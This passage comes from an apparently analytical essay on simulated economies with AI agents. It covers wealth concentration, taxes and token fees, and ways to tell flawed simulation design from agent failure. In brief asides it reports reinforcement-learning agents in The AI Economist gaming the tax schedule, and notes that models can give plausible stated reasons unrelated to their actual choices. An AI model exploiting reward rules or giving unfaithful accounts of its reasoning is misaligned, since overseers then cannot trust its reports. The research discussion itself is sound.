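Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, uses unequal returns to produce concentration in a model of an economy where machines gradually take over most tasks. It has 2,000 households that follow fixed rules, as well as firms, a government and foreign owners, and runs for 600 periods. Households receive different returns on the shares they own, and 92% of a household's advantage or disadvantage carries over to the next period. Wossnig varied only how widely the returns differ, measured by their standard deviation:

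| Standard deviation of returns | Gini coefficient | Share of richest 1% | Share of richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The middle value, five percentage points, comes from research on the returns of real households. The model starts with a Gini coefficient of about 0.6, so wealth becomes more equal in the first case. From the lowest dispersion to the highest, the share of the richest 1% more than triples, while the Gini coefficient rises by about 70%.

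Persistence matters because one good period leads to others. If an agent earns a 5% return this year, and each later year's return is 92% of the previous year's, its wealth eventually grows by about 85%, compared with 5% if the returns stopped after the first year. In a separate test of eight parameters under a wealth tax, the dispersion of returns had the largest influence on the final Gini coefficient, with persistence second.

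In Wossnig's model, no single household ends up with all the wealth, partly because wage earners save and buy shares, and partly because poorer newcomers replace the 2% of households that die each period.

An earlier version of the model generated inequality through a built-in exchange process. Wossnig replaced it with unequal returns, arguing that concentration is informative only if the designer has not built it in. That is an improvement, but the designer still chooses how unequal the returns are. The model shows how much concentration follows from a given spread of returns, but not why some households earn more than others. In a society of AI agents, the reason could be a better model, a better location or better decisions, and only the last is a matter of strategy.

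### Position, skill and early luck

An agent's *position* in a network can make it rich whatever it does. Suppose one agent at the centre of a network has four neighbours that are connected only to it. Every round, each agent pays out the same fraction of its wealth, split equally among its neighbours. Each agent receives as much as it pays out when the central agent has four times as much wealth as each of the others, or half of the total. Greenberg and Gao describe a model of this type in which an agent's wealth depends almost entirely on how many neighbours it has.

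A network can also limit concentration. If three agents stand in a line and the middle one goes broke, the two at the ends can both stay rich because they never trade with each other. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof by Börgers and Greengard that, in many yard-sale models on networks, wealth gathers in the hands of several agents, no two of whom can be neighbours. If three agents dominate a simulation instead of one, the reason may therefore be the limits on who can trade with whom.

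Whether skill makes an agent richer depends on the exchange rule, which sets how a trade is settled. Holding back wealth, for example, gives an agent no advantage in the basic yard-sale model. In another model that Greenberg and Gao review, each agent always keeps a certain share of its wealth out of a trade, and the agents that keep back the most become the richest. In a third, which favours poorer agents, holding back an intermediate share works best.

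Early luck is easy to mistake for skill. If two agents start a yard-sale game with 100 units each, both have a 50% chance of ending up with everything. After the first toss, the winner has 120 of the 200 units and a 60% chance of ending up with everything. A second win raises these to 136 units and 68%. Luck alone has made this agent likely to stay ahead, so its lead at the end of a single run is no evidence of good play.

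Unequal starting wealth has the same effect as early luck. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) notes that the economist Thomas Piketty identifies inherited wealth and unequal returns as main causes of wealth concentration in modern economies.

### A baseline rather than a portrait

Critics object that exchange models leave out most of what happens in an economy. Greenberg and Gao report that one of the main criticisms is that the models assume total wealth never changes, although production, consumption and lending constantly create and destroy it. In the yard-sale model one side of every trade loses, whereas both sides can benefit from an ordinary trade. Its agents also earn no wages and cannot choose their partners or turn down a bad deal. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues agree that the model needs to include production and consumption before anyone uses it to study public policy.

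Whether growth prevents concentration depends on who receives the new wealth. Greenberg and Gao describe an extension in which total wealth grows every round and the program divides the new wealth according to what agents already have. Suppose two agents hold 10 and 90 units and the economy produces another 10. If the program divides these in proportion to wealth, the agents receive 1 and 9, and wealth still condenses as in the basic model. If it divides them in proportion to the square root of wealth, they receive 2.5 and 7.5, which favours the poorer agent enough to prevent condensation.

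Defenders can point out that extended versions match real data well. Polk and Boghosian report that a version with debt, redistribution and an advantage for the wealthy fits the American wealth distribution between 1989 and 2016 with an average error of at most 0.16%. They also fitted it to 14 European countries and concluded that all were close to the threshold at which one holder becomes dominant.

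Different processes can produce similar wealth distributions, so a close fit does not establish that the same process created the wealth. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues suggest that a wealth Gini coefficient above 0.6 probably means that wealth has condensed, unless redistribution is very low. Yet Wossnig's model reaches 0.63 through unequal returns, without coin tosses.

Exchange models are more useful as a baseline for how much concentration to expect from chance and the rules alone. A baseline does not have to resemble a whole economy, but it does have to match the simulation in the features that drive its inequality. A yard-sale baseline suits agents that gamble or haggle over a large part of their wealth. It would be a poor choice for Sugarscape, where agents do not trade and differ in vision and metabolism. In the Pokhara town, where wealth ranks barely changed in two weeks, agents'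 starting holdings are a better baseline than any exchange model.

### What would show that strategy matters

Strategy can affect who becomes rich, how unequal the economy becomes, or both, and these effects need separate tests.

To test whether strategy affects who becomes rich, a researcher could give ten agents equal wealth and equal positions and run the economy 50 times. If only luck mattered, each agent would finish richest about five times. Suppose the one agent with a different model or prompt finishes richest 15 times. By chance, at least one of the ten agents would do that well in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments, so the difference must come from that agent's ability or decisions. But this result would not show that strategy had increased concentration, because in the yard-sale model one agent eventually owns everything even when only luck matters.

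To tell whether the agents' strategy contributed to the concentration of wealth, the researcher has to compare the result with a baseline. The program can repeat each run with the same starting wealth, the same meetings, the same number of trades and stakes of typical size, but with a coin flip deciding who gains. Suppose the richest agent ends up with 30% to 45% of the wealth in these repeats. A result of 40% with LLM agents would then be no reason to attribute the concentration to their strategy, but if the richest agent regularly reached 70%, luck alone would not explain it.

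That extra concentration could still come from unequal ability or position. Running the same model in every role removes most differences in ability, and swapping the agents' positions between runs shows whether the winner always comes from certain positions. If the LLM agents still concentrate wealth more than the baseline does in an economy with equal positions, the remaining explanation is how they behave towards one another.

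The researcher would then need to identify the behaviour responsible. Refusing trades is one candidate, but it does not always affect inequality. Greenberg and Gao describe two models in which agents can turn down a trade because of the wealth gap. As long as the rule for refusing is the same in both directions, it changes how quickly the economy settles but not how unequal it becomes. In a different model, agents traded only with others whose wealth was close to their own, and when the limit on the wealth difference was intermediate, a gap opened between a rich group and a poor one. If LLM agents seem to avoid poorer partners, the researcher can make them accept every partner the program assigns and see whether the extra concentration disappears.

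## Taxes, fees and upkeep costs

Designers can add a tax to try to stop one agent from ending up with everything. Most agent economies already have charges, often called upkeep, metabolism or fees. A charge can protect the poorest agents or bankrupt them, depending on what it applies to and where the money goes.

### What a charge falls on and where the money goes

A flat charge takes the same amount from every agent each round. Masumori and Ikegami's agents, for example, lose one unit of energy by standing still. An income tax takes a share of what an agent earns, and a wealth tax takes a share of what it owns. An extraction charge rises with how much an agent takes from a shared resource, and a computation charge rises with how much text or computing power it uses.

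The program can destroy the money it collects, which makes the charge a sink, or return it to the agents in equal shares, which makes it a transfer. It can also spend the money on the resource, for example by restocking a lake. If the lake's stock doubles every round, each fish added becomes two by the next round, as long as the lake has room.

Suppose three agents hold 10, 30 and 60 units and each earns 4 per round. If the program charges each agent a flat fee of 5 per round and destroys the units it collects, every agent loses 1 unit per round. The poorest runs out after 10 rounds, the next after 30 and the richest after 60. If the program instead divides the collected fees equally among the agents, each gets its 5 back and none runs out.

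A wealth charge of 5% has a different effect, even if the program destroys the money. The agent with 10 units pays 0.5 and ends the round 3.5 richer, while the agent with 60 pays 3 and ends it only 1 richer. An agent with 80 units would pay 4, exactly its income. Every balance therefore moves towards 80, whether it starts above or below. After ten rounds, the three agents hold:

| Charge per round | Money destroyed | Money returned equally |
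|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 5 | 0, 20, 50 | 50, 70, 100 |
| Half of income | 30, 50, 80 | 50, 70, 100 |
| 5% of wealth | 38, 50, 68 | 59, 71, 89 |

Only the wealth charge narrows the gap between the richest and the poorest agents, from 50 units to 30. The flat fee and the income tax leave the gap at 50 because all three agents earn the same. The Gini coefficient still changes because it depends on the size of the gap relative to total wealth. It starts at 0.33, rises to 0.48 if the program destroys the flat fee, which leaves a smaller total, and falls to 0.15 if the program returns the fee, which leaves a larger one.

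In the first version, the designer set the fee above the agents' income, so all three would eventually go bankrupt. They earned and paid the same amounts, but only one would be bankrupt after 20 rounds. A researcher who stopped the simulation then might wrongly conclude that this agent had managed its money badly.

The order of payments matters too. If the program collects the fee before it pays the income, the poorest agent fails in round seven, when it holds 4 units and owes 5.

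### Wealth and income taxes in the yard-sale model

In the yard-sale model, agents bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin, and one agent eventually owns almost everything. Börgers and Greengard point out that a wealth tax prevents this "no matter how small" it is, provided that the program returns the money equally. Each time the program collects the tax, an agent's wealth changes by:

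tax rate × (average wealth − own wealth)

Total concentration of wealth cannot last under a wealth tax that is shared equally among all agents, because when one agent owns nearly everything, trades move almost no wealth and the tax moves the most. Suppose one of 100 agents owns all 10,000 units in the economy. A 1% tax takes 100 units from it and gives 1 unit to every agent, which leaves the owner with 9,901. If the owner then trades with another agent for a stake of 20% of that agent's wealth, only 0.2 units change hands, but the next tax takes a net 98 units from the owner.

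A very small tax still leaves a very unequal economy. Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula to the long-run Gini coefficient for a large population that trades for small stakes:

G ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.37 × ρ^0.594)

Here ρ is the tax rate per trade divided by the square of the stake. With stakes of 10%, a tax of 0.01% per trade leads to a Gini coefficient of about 0.87, a tax of 0.1% to 0.62 and a tax of 1% to 0.30. Each further reduction requires a larger tax increase, and the tax must be more than six times as high to lower the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25.

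A simple income tax only slows concentration. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, a master's thesis, defines income as the change in an agent's wealth over a round, so the program taxes gains and refunds the same share of losses. A 50% tax turns a 20% stake into a 10% stake and leaves the game otherwise unchanged. An agent that is always the poorer player and wins half of its tosses loses half its wealth after about 138 tosses, compared with 34 without the tax. The tax raises no money to share out, because every gain is another agent's loss and the refunds use up the revenue.

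The program could instead tax only the gains and divide the revenue equally among the agents. The thesis reports that this does not prevent concentration either, and Greenberg and Gao mention a proof by Bouleau and Chorro that income taxes alone are not enough. Once one agent owns nearly everything, the others have little to bet, so the stakes are small and produce hardly any income to tax. The dominant agent also keeps its fortune, because the tax does not apply to wealth it already holds.

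These results depend on agents in the yard-sale model earning income only by winning bets. When some agents earn much higher wages than others, taxing income and returning the revenue equally to all agents does narrow the gap in what they can save.

Exempting poorer agents from a wealth tax can make it less effective at reducing inequality if the rate stays the same. In the example with balances of 10, 30 and 60, a 10% tax on all wealth raises 10 units, and returning it equally narrows the gap between richest and poorest from 50 to 45. If each agent's first 40 units are exempt, the same rate raises only 2 units and narrows the gap only to 48. Raising 10 units would then require a 50% tax on wealth above 40, which would narrow the gap to 40.

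Lima, Vieira and Anteneodo (2022), in *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach*, found the same pattern in the yard-sale model. Raising the exemption reduced inequality when they adjusted the tax rate to keep the payout constant, but with a fixed rate it barely changed the Gini coefficient or even increased it. They also confirmed that taxing every agent the same sum and returning the proceeds equally does not stop concentration, since all agents get back exactly what they paid.

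### Charging for the harm done to others

A tax can also discourage overuse of a shared resource. In the doubling lake with five agents, taking an extra fish leaves the taker 0.6 units better off and the other four a total of 1.6 units worse off. A Pigouvian tax charges the taker for the harm to everyone else. With a tax of 1.6 units, taking the extra fish would leave the taker 1 unit worse off, so a selfish agent has no reason to take it.

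The same idea applies to the example of open-access fishing, where a tax of two thirds of a unit per fish raises the stock from 20 to 60, the level a social planner would choose. At that level, a boat catches 0.6 fish a day, pays 0.4 in tax and keeps 0.2, which just covers its costs, so no more boats join.

The boats together catch 24 fish per round and pay 16 in tax, which is the planner's entire profit. If the program destroys the money, the fish recover but the owners are no richer. If it pays every owner an equal share, together they gain the full 16. But if it refunds the money in proportion to each boat's catch, the refund cancels the tax and overfishing resumes.

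*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) tested an extraction tax in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine households live along the river for 100 simulated years. Each chooses how many fields to irrigate, and households upstream get the water first. Heavy irrigation leaves less water for the farms downstream and for the lake at the end of the river, where the households fish.

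In the version with the tax, neighbouring households play a game in which each picks between 0 and 10 fields. A standard algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither household can improve on by changing its own. The households' payoffs include this charge:

tax = rate × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields

At a rate of 0.25, a household whose neighbour irrigates five fields pays 12.5 for five fields of its own and 16.5 for six. The charge therefore rises faster than the number of fields. After 100 years, the results were:

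| Tax rate | Balance of poorest household | Balance of richest household | Activity combining farming and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

Without the tax, three upstream households grew rich and the other six were in debt within about ten years. Even the richest household ended up better off with the tax. The river and the method of choosing were the same in each case, so the incentives must have caused the failure. The size of the benefit is less certain because Shi and colleagues count income from farming and fishing but do not describe what happens to the tax revenue. The households might therefore gain less after tax.

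Shi and colleagues also had LLMs choose the number of fields, but without a tax. They tested three models in two versions of the simulation, prompting each model to be altruistic, balanced or self-interested. The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 cases. The altruistic prompt sometimes made that debt much smaller. With DeepSeek-R1 in one version, the poorest household's balance was −1,204 under the altruistic prompt and −7,133 under the self-interested one. But with gpt-oss-20b in the other version, the balance was lower under the altruistic prompt (−3,122) than under the self-interested one (−895).

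The researchers conclude that changing the payoffs is more effective than prompting, but their comparison cannot fully support this because it also changes who makes the decisions. Even without the tax, the algorithm left the poorest household with less debt than any LLM run did. In one version, LLM farmers kept paying to irrigate fields as their budgets shrank, and never chose to irrigate none. The experiment does not show whether a tax would have stopped them.

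### Programs that learn to set taxes

A tax that discourages overfishing works by reducing the activity it taxes. An income tax can also reduce work, which is a drawback if the designer wants the economy to produce a lot. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trained a program to look for a good compromise between equality and productivity. It was an early and influential experiment with learned taxes, and its agents were not language models.

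The agents learned by reinforcement to gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some earned more per house than others. A separate learning program, the planner, set income-tax rates for each tax period, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's reward was total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient. The agents and the planner learned together, so each had to adapt to changes in the other.

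Compared with an economy without taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and reduced output by 11%. Its combined score for equality and output was 16% higher than that of a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. A 10% gain in equality raises the score as much as a 10% gain in output, so a designer with different priorities might prefer another policy.

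The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. If the rate is 60% on the first 10 units and 20% above that, an agent that earns 10 in each of two periods pays 12 in total, while one that earns nothing in the first period and 20 in the second pays 8. The designers did not program this strategy, and it would not have appeared in a test with fixed, scripted workers.

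*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the workers and the tax planner. The workers have personas based on American census data and respond to taxes by changing how much they work. The planner proposes rates for brackets modelled on the American federal income tax, then revises them after seeing the results. In experiments with up to 100 workers, the planner achieved higher social welfare than Saez's formula, and letting the workers vote periodically raised it further. Social welfare here is the sum of the workers' satisfaction, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that incomes became more equal or that output rose.

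### Paying energy for every token

Real AI agents pay for each token, and so do the five agents that solve jobs for energy in *The Energy Society*. Every token an agent generates costs energy:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √model size

A model with 4 billion parameters pays 0.03 per token, and one with 9 billion pays 0.045. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

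The standard version offers 12 jobs a day. The researchers also ran a version without the size factor and one with only 6 jobs, each five times for 30 rounds. When they told each agent to maximise its own energy, the results were:

| Model | Rounds active: standard | No size charge | 6 jobs | Energy earned per unit spent: standard | No size charge | 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (size 4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.48 |
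| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.42 | 2.76 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 0.55 | 1.74 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 30.0 | 7.2 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 0.46 |

In the standard version, the two larger models shut down in every run. Without the size charge, no agent shut down. The paper's abstract states that larger models spend more than they earn even without the charge, but in these results all five earned more than they spent.

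The comparison does not isolate the effect of charging by size, because removing the size factor also lowers the energy charge for every model. All models are then charged 0.015 per token, which is half the original rate for the small models and a third for the largest. With a flat charge of 0.03 and the same behavior as without the size factor, Qwen3-8B would have gained about 0.87 units of energy for each unit it used, and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.76. Both would still have lost energy, because they generate more tokens than the small models without gaining enough extra energy to offset the charge.

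The higher price doesn't seem to have made the agents more concise. Dividing the energy each agent spent by its price per token suggests that, with or without the size charge, Qwen3.5-9B generated about 10,000 tokens per round and Gemma4-E4B generated between 4,200 and 4,400. The charge therefore worked more as a fixed running cost than as an incentive. The larger models' failure seems to result from the price the designers chose, though a model that could shorten its answers might have avoided it.

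Halving the number of jobs did little harm. The small models stayed active throughout. Qwen3-8B shut down earlier on average, but Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer. The researchers suggest that agents spent less energy choosing from a shorter list.

A simpler explanation is that six jobs were still enough for five agents that can each attempt one a day. Equal numbers of jobs provide 200, 500 and 800 units of energy. If the five agents chose different jobs and solved them all, they could earn up to 3,700 units a day with 12 jobs and 2,800 with 6, only about a quarter less. In the standard version, all five used roughly 1,150 units a day when active. Both versions therefore offered enough energy for everyone, and the larger models failed because they used too much energy on answers that weren't good enough.

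Agents made no donations under the selfish goal. When the researchers told them to maximise the energy of the whole group instead, Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions donating. Nearly all donations went to the two larger models. Qwen3-8B stayed active for 19.2 rounds instead of 14.0 and Qwen3.5-9B for 10.4 instead of 5.2, but Gemma4-E4B now shut down in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one.

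These donations did not serve the group's goal well. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so keeping it active drained the group's energy. The five agents together were active for an average of 112 rounds out of 150, compared with 109 under the selfish goal. The group would have had more energy if it had left the larger models switched off, so the donations are clearer evidence of poor choices than the larger models' running costs are.

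Talking was also expensive. In the standard version, each agent pays for the tokens it uses to recommend an action to every agent before anyone decides. Removing this step under the selfish goal raised Qwen3-8B's average survival from 14.0 to 27.2 rounds and Qwen3.5-9B's from 5.2 to 15.6. It also led several agents to choose the same job more often, 21.0 times per run compared with 12.8. The exact figures are uncertain because results varied widely over only five runs, but the saving in tokens apparently outweighed the loss of coordination.

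### A tax reform on a live platform

In *The Energy Society*, the researchers could rerun the same jobs under different rules. On a live platform, a rule change happens once, often together with other changes. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied such a case on AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents, each running a different LLM, earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning.

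On 19 October 2026, the four highest-scoring agents held 97.2% of the total score, which reflects credits after taxes, refunds and bonuses. By 25 October they held 49.4%, or 56.7% if agents that may belong to the same owner count as one.

The platform had changed its income tax on the evening of 19 October. The old rates rose from 0% to 98% of an agent's daily earnings. The new rates are 25% on the first 200 credits, 50% on the next 200 and 75% above that, so an agent that earns 600 credits a day now pays 300. By themselves, a higher bottom rate and a lower top rate should help the largest earners, so the reform does not obviously explain their decline.

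Two days later, the platform raised the rewards for some types of steps and replaced the rule by which some agents chose what to do next. The new rule changed those agents' behaviour directly, whatever the incentives were. Lei and Lei say they cannot separate the effects of these changes and do not claim that any one of them caused the drop.

The drop is suspiciously large. Lei and Lei define the score as cumulative, and the top four agents' share had already fallen to about 50% by 22 October. Unless the leaders' scores shrank, the combined score of the other 18 agents must have grown at least 35-fold in about three days. The platform may have recalculated old scores, in which case part of the decline would come from a change in measurement.

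After the changes, the ten highest-scoring agents still held 92% to 93% of the total. Lei and Lei give no earlier figure for the top ten, but it must have been at least 97.2%, since the top four alone had held that much. Most of the share the top four lost therefore went to the next six agents, and the remaining twelve had only 7% or 8% between them.

The platform announced that agents would earn ten times the usual reward for continuing a chain at a depth of four steps or more. Lei and Lei found that the code typically paid 2.85 times the reward, and only under four conditions. If an agent continued its own step first, nobody could earn the bonus for that step. An agent could therefore have made a sensible choice based on the announcement and still lost out.

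The first author created and runs AITRAP and introduced both sets of changes. The paper states that this author operates none of the 22 agents but created test entries through one of them, apparently the one with the second-highest score. Lei and Lei published most of their data, so others can check the calculations, but the platform's records cannot show what would have happened if only the tax had changed.

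## How to tell a failure of design from a failure of the agents

Researchers can change one rule in a simulation, rerun it and compare the results, which they can't do on a live platform such as AITRAP. This lets them find out why an economy failed, provided they know which causes to look for.

### Three causes of failure

The task was *infeasible* if nothing the agents were allowed to do could have succeeded. Five agents that each need 12 fish a round can't all survive for long on a lake that yields at most 50 a round, however well they fish.

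With a *bad incentive*, the agents could have succeeded, but each gained by overusing the resource. Suppose the five agents need only 5 fish each, but the designer scores each agent only on its catch in the current round. Leaving a fish in the lake then adds nothing to an agent's score, so a selfish agent takes all it can.

In an *agent failure*, success was feasible and in each agent's interest, but the agents didn't achieve it. The emptied lakes in GovSim are an example, since every agent would have caught more over the year if the group had shown restraint. An agent benefits from restraint only if the others hold back too, so a group whose members distrust one another can fail even if each of them reasons well. Letting the agents talk before the first harvest would test whether distrust was the cause.

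Agent failures come from either incompetence or a harmful strategy. An incompetent agent pursues its goal badly, for example because it miscalculates or can't use the controls. An agent with a harmful strategy knows its action will harm the others and takes it anyway, though it could have reached its goal without harming them.

One way to tell a design failure from an agent failure is to give the agents the correct calculation. Incompetent agents should improve, as many models did in GovSim when they were given the safe catch as a hint. A second way is to offer a harmless action with the same reward and see whether the agents switch to it. The agents' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice.

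### The procedure

Li and Tao argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) that researchers often credit agents with outcomes that the environment produced through its rules, the order in which agents act or the information they see. They also complain that many studies present a few selected transcripts, with few baseline comparisons and little information on how much results vary between runs. The following steps address both problems, and their order matters because a mistake in an early step can make the later results meaningless.

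1. Check the accounts. Sources minus sinks must equal the change in the total, and the event that counts as failure must be able to happen.
2. Calculate whether success is feasible, given the agents' needs, the yield and the length of the run.
3. Run two benchmarks, one with a planner that chooses for the whole group and one with selfish agents that each choose for themselves. If only the planner succeeds, the incentives are at fault. If both succeed and the AI agents fail, suspicion falls on the agents.
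4. Run scripted baselines, to see what simple rules achieve in the same environment.
5. Add an abundance control, a version in which the resource is plentiful. Agents that ruin even a plentiful resource may be misreading the controls or following a prompt that encourages overuse.
6. Run every model in every environment with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix chance events such as droughts.
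7. Vary the wording of the prompt, the length of the run and whether the agents know that length.

### A collapse that could never happen

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports a flaw in its own experiment that shows why researchers must test the failure condition. Groups of four LLM agents share a store of materials that starts with 200 units and can hold 300. In each of eight periods, every agent requests between 0 and 36 units. The store then refills by 20% of its empty space if the group took less than half of the units in it, and by 10% otherwise. The program removes all four agents if the store is still empty after refilling, but this can never happen because an empty store always refills by at least 30 units.

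That condition can never be met. An empty store has 300 units of free space, so refilling always adds at least 30. All 135 groups avoided collapse, as any group would have. The program also grants every request in full, even when the agents ask for more than the store holds. One agent's greed therefore can't hurt another, so the experiment contains no shared-resource problem.

Nearly every group of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents finished with exactly 30 units in the store, but scripted agents reach the same level without coordinating. Those that always request 36 units get there after two periods, and those that request random amounts get there after four. Without these comparisons, the result could easily be mistaken for precise coordination. A quick check before such an experiment is to run the greediest possible script, which should cause a collapse, and a very cautious one, which should not.

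One result holds despite the flaw. In one version, each agent also has a private reserve that starts at 50 units, gains whatever the agent requests and loses 20 each period. An agent goes bankrupt, and the program removes it, when its reserve reaches zero, so it must request an average of about 13.75 units per period to last all eight periods. Of the 60 agents running on each model, 13 went bankrupt with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 with Llama 4 Maverick and 19 with Amazon Nova Pro. All of them could have requested 36 units without harming anyone.

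Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the dilemma in the description and ignored the rules in force. Restraint would make sense for an agent that believed the store could run out. But scripted agents that took 13.75 units each still left 75 in the store after eight periods. The real agents could have both stayed solvent and protected the store, so incompetence is the more likely explanation. Nova's agents raised their requests over time, but too late for many of them.

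Downes and colleagues also have a broader theory, that language models learn to describe conflicts of interest without having anything at stake in one. No agent in their experiment behaved like a free rider, whereas about 30% of people did in the human study they use for comparison. They concede, however, that their environment gave agents nothing to free-ride on. Li and Tao's view implies that a better environment would produce more realistic behaviour, while Downes and colleagues expect it would not. The experiment cannot settle this, because both sides would predict failure in an environment this flawed.

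### What random traders can achieve

The best-known scripted baseline comes from economics. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let simple programs trade in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce offers, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller had a cost. The programs chose their prices at random and learned nothing. Their only rule was never to buy above their value or sell below their cost.

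These random traders achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders. The market's rules account for most of this result. If a seller with a cost of 40 meets a buyer who values the good at 100, their trade creates a gain of 60 at any price in between, and the price determines only how they split it. A researcher who put LLM agents into this market and saw them reach 98% would learn very little about their intelligence.

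If AI agents and a script that takes only what it needs both exhaust a resource, that isn't evidence that the agents reasoned worse than the script. If the script succeeds, success was possible and required no intelligence. But a better plan may exist even when the script fails, so scripts can't replace the planner benchmark.

### How much of a failure was avoidable

Suppose that an economy has random droughts and a researcher runs it with 100 different seeds. The best policy survives in 60 of the runs and the AI agents survive in 20. Of the agents' 80 percentage points of failure, 40 were unavoidable and 40 were avoidable. A selfish benchmark can divide the avoidable part further. If selfish agents that plan perfectly survive in 45 runs, the accounts look like this:

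| | Runs survived | Extra failures | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 60% | 40 points | Infeasible task |
| Selfish benchmark | 45% | 15 points | Bad incentive |
| AI agents | 20% | 25 points | Agent failure |

If a simple script survived in 30 runs, the agents would have done better by following it than by reasoning for themselves.

This division depends on accurate benchmarks. A search may miss the best policy, which makes some avoidable failures look unavoidable. A planner given the timing of droughts in advance succeeds in runs where no real agent could have known what to do, so the agents are wrongly blamed for failing there. The benchmark runs must also use the same seeds as the agents' runs, or the agents may do worse just from having more droughts.

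LLM runs are expensive, so researchers often have only ten or so. If the best policy survived in six of ten runs and the agents in two, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. But benchmarks cost little to run. If thousands of runs show that the best policy survives 60% of the time, equally good agents would survive in two or fewer of ten runs only about 1% of the time.

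Comparing models across environments shows whether one struggles only under certain conditions. If two models both survive 80% of runs when food is plentiful and 20% when it is scarce, scarcity explains the drop. If one of them still survives 70% of runs under scarcity, most of the other model's failures there are avoidable. Swapping models in a single environment, as in the Pokhara town, can't show this. Each comparison should also change only one rule. The fee test in *The Energy Society* changed more than one, because removing the charge for model size also made tokens cheaper for everyone.

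Knowing when a run will end can change behaviour too. In the version of Downes and colleagues' experiment without private reserves, Claude's requests in the final period were 17.7 units above its mid-game average, and Llama's were 9.2 units above. Looking only at the final period would make these agents seem much greedier than they had been until then.

### The energy reserve: a nearly complete test

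Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues carried out several of these steps in their experiment on a shared energy reserve. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of the same model in each run. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs across the three models.

Each agent has 7.25 kWh of surplus energy by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which it can switch off 3 kWh. It can store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to the reserve. At night, it requests energy from the reserve, and if the four requests add up to more than the reserve holds, the program reduces them all by the same proportion. The grid supplies the rest at a high cost. Each agent's prompt includes the instruction to keep its own supply going "for as long as the run lasts". The agents can't communicate, and they see the current state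 of the reserve but no history.

The main measure is the reserve gap:

reserve gap = average over all rounds of max(0, M − S) / M

S is the energy left in the reserve at the end of the night. M is half the reserve's capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. If M is 30 kWh and the reserve ends four nights at 36, 24, 15 and 0 kWh, the gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.425.

The four main conditions are the demand-to-yield ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. In a fifth condition, the reserve regrew quickly but demand was also higher, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The table shows the average gaps together with the benchmarks, whose discount factor is the weight that an agent gives to each round relative to the one before:

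| | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agents, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agents, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
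| Script that covers its own need | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The first two columns are the controls, and all three models pass them. The planner keeps the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition, so the task was feasible. At a ratio of 1.2, preserving the reserve also leads to a smaller total loss than draining it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count a kWh from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh of switched-off demand as a loss of 0.5. By their equations, the small nightly saving that preserves the reserve would have added less than 25 to the group's losses over the whole run. Draining it adds nothing for 13 rounds and then about 5.5 per round, or roughly 55 by the end, even if the agents switch off flexible demand instead of buying from the grid.

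### Were the agents short-sighted?

Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 preserve the reserve, so by that standard the depletion was a failure of the agents. With a discount factor of 0.90, selfish agents drain the reserve whenever the ratio is above 1, and a bad incentive would explain the same depletion. The diagnosis therefore depends on how much the agents should have valued the future.

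Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like "impatient optimisers". They say this describes what happened to the reserve and does not measure how the models value the future. They add that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could have had the same effect.

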